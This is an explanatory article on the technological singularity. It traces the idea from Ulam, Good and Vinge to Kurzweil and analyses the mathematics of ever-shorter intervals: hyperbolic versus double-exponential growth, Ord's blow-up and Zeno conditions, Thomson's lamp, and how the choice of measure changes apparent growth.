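# The technological singularity as a series of ever-shorter intervals: whether the idea is coherent and what it assumes about human adaptation

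## What does it mean to say that technology is heading for a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology changes so fast, or comes so far under the control of minds more capable than human ones, that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where the ordinary rules break down. Some forecasters have predicted a date. The best known, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, has said since 2005 that the singularity will come around 2045. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it had already begun, and described it as one long exponential curve with no single tipping point.

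In many versions of the idea, each invention supplies tools that shorten the time needed to make the next one. Thousands of years lie between writing and the printing press, about five hundred between the press and the computer, and about fifty between the computer and the World Wide Web. If the pattern continued, inventions would come closer and closer together as they approached a particular date, which would be the singularity.

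### Doubling time and exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is constant. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads spreading over a lake. If the pads double every three days and now cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 per cent, they will cover 1/64 after three days and still only 1/16 after nine. They will cover half the lake on day 18 and all of it on day 21, so most of the spread will happen in the last week.

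A quantity that starts at A and has a doubling time T reaches A × 2^(t/T) after a time t. The formula gives a finite number for any date, even one after the lake has run out of room.

Growth can also be superexponential, which means that the doubling time itself gets shorter. Some superexponential curves stay finite at every date, but others reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. If the first doubling of the lily pads took three days and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would, in theory, fit into six days. Most of the forecasters do not have a curve that reaches infinity in mind, although the name "singularity" suggests one.

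### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life", which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

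The account is only one sentence long, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's, and contains no date, curve or mention of intelligent machines. It is unclear from the obituary whether either man meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, the term refers to a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no single value, not even infinity.

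But the sentence is about both technology and human life, and later writers have tended to keep only the part about technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) quotes the remark with an ellipsis in place of the words about human life. Kurzweil uses the same ellipsis in *The Six Epochs*, where he also takes von Neumann to be saying that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only "accelerating".

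The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion, with human intelligence left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

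Good believed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to extracts reproduced on organism.earth. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's prediction that one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. None did, but Good's argument does not depend on that date. It also does not specify how long each round of redesign would take.

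Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected von Neumann's term to Good's machines. He first used the term on a panel in 1982, then in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the extract quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a writer, because he thought writers could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

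The novel *Marooned in Realtime*, published in 1986, contains the purest version of the idea that progress comes in ever-shorter intervals. In its future history, more and more powerful inventions arrive faster and faster, until they are beyond human comprehension.

Vinge made the full argument in the 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It names four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge therefore expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that it would be surprising if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

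The account of what would follow rests on an analogy with animals, which can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass other animals. They would speed up progress, including the creation of even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". On this account, the intervals shrink because each generation of minds is better at inventing than the last.

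Vinge also described how the singularity could fail to happen. If engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines but no superhuman intelligence.

Kurzweil instead argued from trends. The 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* proposed a "law of accelerating returns", and Kurzweil's 2001 essay explained the reasoning. Evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil calls this change of method a paradigm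 shift.

The essay's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. It follows from the claim that the pace doubles every decade, if one credits each decade with the speed reached at its end. Ten years at double speed make 20 years of progress, ten at four times the speed make 40, and so on up to ten years at 1,024 times the speed, for a total of 20,460. (If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 14,800. The figure was only ever meant as an order of magnitude.)

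In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. *The Six Epochs* supports this with charts in which the gaps between milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, keep shrinking. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still put the date at about 2045 and stressed that the word "singularity" is a metaphor.

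### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2009), lists nine uses of the term. They include a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Most of the discussion, though, falls under three uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had already distinguished the same three on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), where he gave each a modest form and a strong one.

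Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological change rises over time. Kurzweil is its chief advocate. In the modest form, existing technology speeds the development of new technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, the change follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given technology will arrive.

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, which, once it is advanced enough, produces greater intelligence. In Yudkowsky's strong form of the idea, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then runs at the speed of electronics instead of neurons and takes intelligence far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

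Vinge originally used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people cannot foresee what happens. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The strong form of the claim rests on an analogy with chess. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a mind much cleverer than their own will do.

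The modest forms of the three ideas fit together well enough, and Vinge's 1993 essay draws on all of them, but the strong forms contradict each other. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the prediction horizon, because the forecast requires guessing what smarter minds will do. The forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would leave the old trend line once those minds took over the research. Yudkowsky complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people mash the three ideas together into "Singularity paste".

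These claims differ greatly in what they assume about shrinking intervals. A prediction horizon doesn't require the intervals to shrink at all. One machine cleverer than any human would be enough to create it, even if that machine took a century to build and never built another.

An intelligence explosion needs a loop that keeps multiplying, but such a loop does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose that each improvement leads, one year later, to 1.5 further improvements of the same size. The yearly number of improvements then doubles about every 1.7 years, which is exponential growth. To reach infinity at a finite date, the generation time, meaning the time that one trip round the loop takes, would have to fall towards zero quickly enough. Good's argument does not include that premise, and Vinge's includes part of it, in the phrase about a shorter time scale. However, Vinge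 did not claim that anything would become infinite. Vinge (2005) told a conference that a singularity in the mathematical sense is a place where some regularity breaks down, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

Kurzweil's 2001 essay holds that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. The interval therefore shrinks with the passage of time, not with each shift. If shifts now come every eight years, they will come every four years a decade from now and every two years a decade after that. The intervals become arbitrarily short, but only finitely many shifts happen by any given date. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, and calls the result "double" exponential growth. A simple example is the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the one before. The sequence grows faster than exponentially, but every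 term is finite. *The Six Epochs* says explicitly that growth rates would look vertical to an ordinary human observer but that there would be no mathematical break.

Versions that require the gaps to shrink to nothing are rarer. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), a book about great changes in how people see the world, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins dated the coming steps to 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the end of the series to 2053. The first gap is 24 years and the second is 6, a quarter as long. If each later gap is also a quarter of the one before, the remaining gaps add up to two years, so the steps run out in 2053. Sandberg lists infinite progress in a finite time as the last of the nine meanings and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who placed an infinite store of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe.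 Sandberg also regretted the use of the word "singularity", because it has led some critics to assume that the subject involves a literal infinity and to dismiss it as bad physics.

Some later writers kept the other half of Ulam's sentence, about the mode of human life. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the SF Dictionary, defines a singularity solely by its effect on people, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms them. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds the world would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Kurzweil concedes that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but says that people will merge with their machines. In the 2024 book he expects them to improve their own minds "quickly enough to adapt".

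That leaves two questions. The first is whether the idea is coherent: whether ever-shorter intervals can converge on a date, what the intervals measure, and whether anything in history or in current AI behaves that way. The second is whether technological progress can outpace human adaptation or has to wait for it. Human adaptation is the learning, emotional adjustment and reorganisation by which people and institutions come to live with a new technology, and it takes time.

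## Can infinitely many shrinking intervals fit into a finite time?

Infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time if they shrink fast enough. A standard example starts with computers that double in speed every two years. Suppose that programs as capable as human engineers take over the design work and run on the computers they design. After two years the computers are twice as fast, and so are the designers, who can then do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

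Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time. After ten doublings, the computers run at 1,024 times their starting speed, and 34 hours remain. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The series has no last doubling, but every doubling ends before the four years are up.

### Where the four years come from

Yudkowsky used this series in 1996. Hanson (1996) quoted his argument in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a futurist mailing list. The argument depends on replacing calendar years with "subjective" years, meaning years of work as the designers experience them. Computer power had been doubling every two calendar years, and Yudkowsky assumed it would double every two subjective years. Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that the switch to subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

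Kitchen (1996), in a reply under the same title, thought that speed alone would be enough, but doubted the switch of clocks. Human designers already used compilers, simulators and layout tools that ran on the latest machines, and there were far more designers than a few decades earlier. The effort going into each doubling had therefore been growing all along, yet the doubling time had not shrunk much. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, with a constant though perhaps shorter doubling time.

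Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, had reached infinity in a different way eleven years earlier. When he made the calculation in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The two main quantities in his model are c, the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys.

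- dc/dt = Rx: spending at a rate R adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(log x)/dt = Ac: computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers.

Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c² term, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive budget. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half.

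Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells Solomonoff's idea as a series of intervals, which Solomonoff himself did not write out. In Ord's version, the first doubling takes two years and the singularity comes after four years.

### Intervals that shrink too slowly

Now let the intervals be 2/1, 2/2, 2/3 and 2/4 years, and so on: two years, one year, eight months, six months. The first two are the same as in the halving series. Each interval is shorter than the one before, and they eventually become shorter than a second, but their total has no limit. The third and fourth intervals add up to more than a year. The next four last at least three months each, so they add at least another year. The next eight last at least a month and a half each, so they also add at least a year. Each later group, with twice as many intervals as the one before, does the same.

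The total grows very slowly. A thousand intervals take about 15 years and a million take about 29. Still, only finitely many fit before any given date, so nothing becomes infinite by then.

The table compares five patterns, assuming that each interval brings one doubling.

| Successive intervals, in years | Time for infinitely many | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | no limit | exponential |
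| 2, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛, … (never below 1) | no limit | settles into a faster exponential |
| 2, 1, ⅔, ½, … (2/n) | no limit | roughly double exponential, no singularity |
| 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛, … (2/n²) | about 3.3 years | singularity |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … (each half the last) | 4 years | singularity, along a hyperbola |

The third row is very close to the boundary between infinite and finite totals. If the nth interval is 2/n^1.01 years instead of 2/n, the intervals add up to about 201 years, so the series reaches a singularity, which the 2/n series never does. The two patterns would look almost identical for the first few dozen steps.

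### Growth without steps

Most mathematical models of the singularity treat growth as continuous rather than as a series of separate steps. They use a differential equation, which gives how fast a quantity A is growing at each moment. The simplest is dA/dt = kA, in which the speed of growth is proportional to A. Its solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is about 0.69/k.

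*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) starts from the equation dA/dt = kIA, where A is the level of AI and I is the intelligence of the engineer. As long as the engineers are human, I stays constant and A grows exponentially. Once AI does the engineering, I equals A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA².

To solve it, divide both sides by A² and add up the changes from time zero. The result is 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, which rearranges to

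A = (1/k)/(t* − t), where t* = 1/(kA₀).

This is hyperbolic growth, which has the form A = C/(t* − t). As t approaches t*, the denominator approaches zero and A grows without bound. Going from A to 2A takes 1/(2kA), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbola is a smooth version of the halving series, and if the first doubling takes two years, t* is again four years from the start.

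The smooth version reaches infinity sooner, though, if both start from the same human rate of progress. In Yudkowsky's series, the designers work at their old speed until a whole doubling is complete. In the differential equation, they benefit from every small improvement at once. If the doubling time under human designers is two years, the equation puts the singularity about 2.9 years after the machines take over.

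Kendiukhov used processor performance as a rough measure of AI, with a doubling time of 18 months, and got 2.2 years. If human intelligence was 100 times the level of AI at the time, AI would take about ten years to catch up, and adding the 2.2 years put the singularity 12 years away. If the growth law is right, changing the assumed gap by a factor of ten would move the date by less than five years. Kendiukhov offered the figures only as an illustration.

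A hyperbola is also hard to recognise early on. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed this out in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which presents a similar model. In his model, computing speed barely rises at first, then grows in a way that could be mistaken for exponential, and only afterwards heads for infinity.

A growth rate between kA and kA² can be superexponential without producing a singularity. An example is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. Log A then grows at a rate equal to its own value, so it grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil has in mind.

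Kurzweil chose this equation partly for that reason. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". A simple model also supports the equation. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A.

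### The blow-up condition

A single test separates the growth laws that reach infinity from those that do not. Write the law as dA/dt = f(A), so that f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. Climbing by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. The whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), added up from A₀ to infinity.

A reaches infinity at t* if this total is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f(A) must also be positive at every level along the way, because otherwise growth would stall.

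For kA², the total time is 1/(kA₀), the same t* as before. For kA, the time needed to reach a level A increases with log A, which has no limit. For A log A, it increases with log(log A), which also has no limit but rises extremely slowly. In this last model, A would grow from about 2.7 to 10¹⁰⁰ in 5.4 units of time, but it would never become infinite in a finite time.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact threshold at which growth produces a singularity in finite time. He began with powers, dx/dt = x^r. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls toward 1, and it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

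Moravec then tried functions that grow more slowly than any such power. Multiplying x by 1 + log x gives a double exponential and no singularity, but squaring that factor brings the singularity back. Multiplying by a third factor instead, to get a function like x log x log log x, gives a triple exponential without a singularity, and raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back again. The pattern continues with each further logarithm, so there is no slowest growth law that leads to a singularity.

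Many economic models leave this middle ground out. They assume that the speed of growth is proportional to some power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord objects that this conclusion comes from the choice of formula. He concedes that, among smooth growth laws, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that duplicated effort, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push a real process out of that range.

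The blow-up condition depends on how fast A grows at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only a limited range. Growth could slow down or speed up beyond that range. Strongly increasing returns within it are therefore some evidence that a singularity lies ahead, but not confirmation, and diminishing returns do not rule one out.

### When each improvement takes time

In a differential equation, improvements feed back instantly, but someone has to design, build and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker is also delayed. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. Steps that short hardly matter, but the feedback loops that might improve AI can take months or years.

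A delay in feedback can prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. If a level A starts at 1 and grows by the square of its current value, instant feedback gives dA/dt = A², and A reaches infinity at time 1. If each gain arrives only after one unit of time, the levels at times 0 through 5 are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double exponential, but the level is only 2 at time 1 and remains finite at every later time.

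Ord generalises this by letting the length of the steps vary. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive trips round the feedback loop, and let each trip add some gain to A. His theorem, published in August 2026, states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
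- The gains add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips are complete by any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below it no matter how many trips there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many trips fit in before a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

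Both conditions must hold, however strongly one of them is met. Suppose every trip multiplies A by 2^A, which soon produces numbers too large to write down, while the generation times shrink as 1/n. Those times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Suppose instead that the nth trip adds only 1/n, while the generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01. This process does have a singularity, even though its gains keep shrinking. In Ord's terms, a curve's slope is its rise divided by its run, and the slope becomes infinite only because the run shrinks to zero.

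The halving series passes this test, because faster designers finish each generation sooner. A singularity does not require each generation of machines to be twice as fast as the last. If machines of the nth generation work n times as fast as the first, the intervals shrink as 1/n and there is no singularity, but there is one if they work n² times as fast. Ord credits this refinement to Moravec. The exact boundary is again n log n log log n and so on.

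Ord argues that superexponential growth without a singularity, a curiosity under smooth growth laws, becomes the normal case when growth happens in steps that take time. A singularity then requires generation times to approach zero, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make them arbitrarily short.

### Why a falling doubling time is not enough

People usually measure growth by its doubling time, but a doubling time can keep shrinking without producing a singularity. Suppose a new AI system appears once a year, and the ability of each is the square of the one before: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Ability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time is therefore twelve months in the first year, then six months, three months and six weeks.

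These figures halve each time, just as the intervals do in Yudkowsky's series. Adding them up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … would wrongly predict a singularity after two years, when ability is only 16. That sum counts each doubling time once, but the second year contains two doublings of six months and the third contains four of three months. Each year's doublings take a full year, so the total time has no limit. To produce the four-year series, the doubling time would have to halve with every doubling, and here it halves only once a year.

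Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on Princeton's CITP blog, that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that falls to zero, and that even ordinary superexponential growth does not produce a singularity. He added that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano disputed that in the comments, saying that human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then by 0.1 and then by 1. If those figures are right, Felten's generalisation was too broad, but rising growth rates do not by themselves lead to infinity. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued for ever, growth would be superexponential, but the ability would still be finite at every date.

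### Zeno and Thomson's lamp

Even if the intervals add up to a finite time, there is an older doubt about whether anything could complete infinitely many steps. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that a runner must first cover half of the course, then half of what remains, and so on without end. He concluded that nobody can complete any journey, because doing so would require completing infinitely many shorter ones.

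A common reply to Zeno's paradox of the runner is that the distances add up to a finite length and the times to a finite time. But the runner makes one continuous run that we can describe as infinitely many journeys, while the halving series consists of separate acts, each with a beginning and an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction between Zeno's runner and a machine, and describes an intermediate case, a "staccato" run in which the runner pauses for a shorter time at each stage.

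The philosopher J. F. Thomson thought the distinction was decisive. His paper *Tasks and Super-Tasks* (1954) used the word "super-task" for the completion of infinitely many separate tasks. One of his targets was Bertrand Russell, who in the 1930s had imagined a man whose skill grows so fast that he does each task in half the time the previous one took, and so finishes them all in twice the time of the first. This man is an early version of the self-improving computer. Russell held that the feat was merely "medically" impossible.

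Thomson replied that Russell had confused two claims. For any number n, one can imagine a machine that writes down the first n whole numbers in just under two minutes. It does not follow that one can imagine a machine that writes down all of them in two minutes, because each of these infinitely many possible machines writes down only finitely many numbers.

He then tried to show that a super-task leads to a contradiction. A reading lamp has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off at first. Someone presses the button once in the first minute, again in the next half-minute, again in the next quarter-minute, and so on. Thomson argued that the lamp cannot be on when the two minutes are up, because the person never turned it on without at once turning it off. He argued that it cannot be off either, because after the first press the person never turned it off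 without at once turning it on. Yet the lamp must be either on or off at that point.

In *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, Benacerraf (1962) identified a gap in the argument. The instructions settle the state of the lamp at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not at two minutes. Aladdin could follow them and find his lamp on at the end, and Bernard could follow the same instructions and find his off, without contradiction in either case. To get a contradiction, Thomson would need a further premise, that the earlier states logically determine the final one, and he did not supply it.

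Benacerraf illustrated the point with a genie who must run from 0 to 1 but dreads arriving. The genie shrinks in proportion to the distance left, so he is half his original height at the halfway point and an eighth of it when an eighth of the course remains. He vanishes at 1, having occupied every point before it but not 1 itself.

Benacerraf added that none of this proves a super-task is possible. Super-tasks would be contradictory if the meaning of "task" required every task to take at least some minimum time, but he doubted that it does. He also doubted that anyone could describe a situation in which we would be justified in saying that someone had completed infinitely many tasks.

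Like the lamp, the halving series contains no contradiction, but it determines the computers' speed only at moments before the end of year four, not at that moment or afterwards. The lamp at least has two ordinary states it could end up in, while the computers have already passed every finite speed. With a starting speed of 1 and a singularity at year four, the formula for the hyperbola gives a speed of −4 at year five, which is meaningless for a computer.

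### What the modellers take infinity to mean

The people who built these models did not expect anything to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the weakest assumption in his own equations was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and the belief that further technologies would follow was based on past performance. In his example, the equations reached infinity in 11 years. He called that "a bit high", but expected the artificial and human research community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

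A curve that goes to infinity at t* can still be useful. People disagree about how capable a machine must be for its arrival to count as a singularity, but Kendiukhov points out that such a curve passes every level they might choose before t*. He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard singularities as mathematical idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

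A simple "resistive term" is enough to remove the infinity, and there is always one, according to a contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to Vinge. For example, one can subtract kA³/K from the right side of dA/dt = kA², where K is a very large number. While A is much smaller than K, the extra term makes almost no difference and growth is close to hyperbolic. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

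Ord accepts that something of this kind will probably happen, and does not count it against the models. Exponential growth always runs into a limit too, but it still describes well how many processes begin. A hyperbola could describe a process well while A increased by many orders of magnitude, and then fail. On this view, the equations must already have stopped applying by t*. For instance, if no doubling could take less than a month, the four-year series would break down after five doublings, with the computers 32 times as fast as at the start. Growth would then at best be exponential, with a doubling every month.

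## What exactly is supposed to be doubling?

In the growth laws above, A can stand for computing speed, the size of a research community or the level of AI. Popular accounts often use something vaguer. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, the function that grows toward infinity is "the rate of progress itself". Computing speed is measured in calculations per second, but progress has no agreed unit. The same history can look accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on the unit a forecaster picks.

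### What a "year of progress" measures

Kurzweil's estimate that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress is the best-known attempt to quantify progress. One year of progress here means what the world achieves in a year at the pace of 2000. If that pace doubles every decade, the century's total is 20,460 such years, with half of that progress coming in the last decade.

This unit is a comparison between one pace and another, and it doesn't include a way to measure pace. To check whether 2001 to 2010 contained twenty years of progress, someone would have to count what the year 2000 produced and then count the next decade's output in the same way. Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, which requires a rule for what qualifies as one and whether a big one counts more than a small one.

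The number of doublings depends heavily on what one counts. Kurzweil also expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. A factor of a trillion trillion is about eighty doublings, but the pace of progress doubles only ten times in the century.

The sum also keeps the doubling time at ten years, although the same essay claims that the acceleration is itself accelerating. If the doubling time fell to five years in 2050, the total would be about 328,000 years.

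The rule gives odd results when applied to the past. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post about the 20,000-year claim, points out that doubling every ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the world made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. It takes progress to mean something like knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concludes that Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong".

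The problem arises even within the twentieth century, so it would remain if Kurzweil replied that the pace took much longer to double in the distant past. *The Six Epochs* puts that century's achievements at about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. A ten-year doubling time gives that figure, with ten of the twenty years falling in the 1990s. The 1990s would then have brought as much progress as the previous ninety years, which included powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear power and the transistor. That may be true of computing, but it is hard to believe of technology as a whole.

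It is also easy to lose track of the unit. According to a summary of *Kurzweil's Law*, a 2005 talk by Kurzweil, the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 10,000 years". The sum actually gives about 10,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. By the same doubling rule, the last 10,000 years contained only about twenty years of progress at that pace, so the two statements differ by a factor of about 500.

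Another misreading turns Kurzweil's forecast into a literal singularity. *The Six Epochs* predicts another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess took these figures as the start of an endless halving: 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth interval, less than thirty years after the start, a whole twentieth century of change would take about eight hours, which Bess called absurd.

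Each interval brings an equal amount of progress, not a doubling. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress, measured at the starting pace, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The first two intervals are close to Kurzweil's figures, but the later ones shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, so their total has no limit. The fifteenth takes about eleven months, and intervals would not shrink to eight hours until the 2140s.

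### The same progress on different scales

Even in computing, the doubling time depends on what is being measured. Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often restate it as a claim about speed or cost, with a doubling time of eighteen months. According to the economist Arnold Kling, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi found that the data tend to show a longer doubling time for every version, perhaps closer to three years. Over thirty years, doubling every eighteen months multiplies computing power by about a million, and doubling every three years by about a thousand.

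Users may see less improvement than either figure suggests. In a comment on John Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, said that the speed of image processing had doubled about once a decade. Processors had improved faster, but memory and disks had not kept up.

A change of scale can even change the type of growth. Ord gives the example of chess, where researchers measure a program's strength by its Elo rating. The rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning: a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Suppose that a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 400 points every ten years. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

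| Measure | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | straight line |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | exponential |
| Games won | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | levels off |

All three rows describe the same games, so a researcher who reports that chess programs improve only linearly could just as well report that they improve exponentially.

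Models of computing have the same ambiguity. Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as when a better sorting method runs on a better circuit. Steady growth in knowledge then produces exponential growth in speed. Kurzweil's model makes speed proportional to knowledge, so both grow exponentially. Both models can fit the same history of computing speed, but only Kurzweil's implies that knowledge was accelerating.

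Moravec thought his own assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil called his "conservative", because independent innovations multiply each other's effects.

### What survives a change of unit

Switching to a logarithmic scale can turn superexponential growth into exponential growth. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, each term is the square of the one before, but the base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which grow exponentially. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. A claim that some ability is growing superexponentially therefore means little without a reason to prefer the scale on which it is measured.

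A singularity does survive when a quantity is replaced by its logarithm. If the quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, only more slowly. In Moravec's model, once computers do all the research, speed follows a hyperbola and knowledge follows the logarithm of that hyperbola, and both become infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. If one measure meets the blow-up condition, so does every measure similar to it.

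A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas some measures can grow for ever. Suppose an AI system completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly, and this figure rises by one percentage point a year. On average, it fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five years and once in 100 after nine years. After ten years it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That number follows the hyperbola 100/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, even though the success rate rose by the same amount every year.

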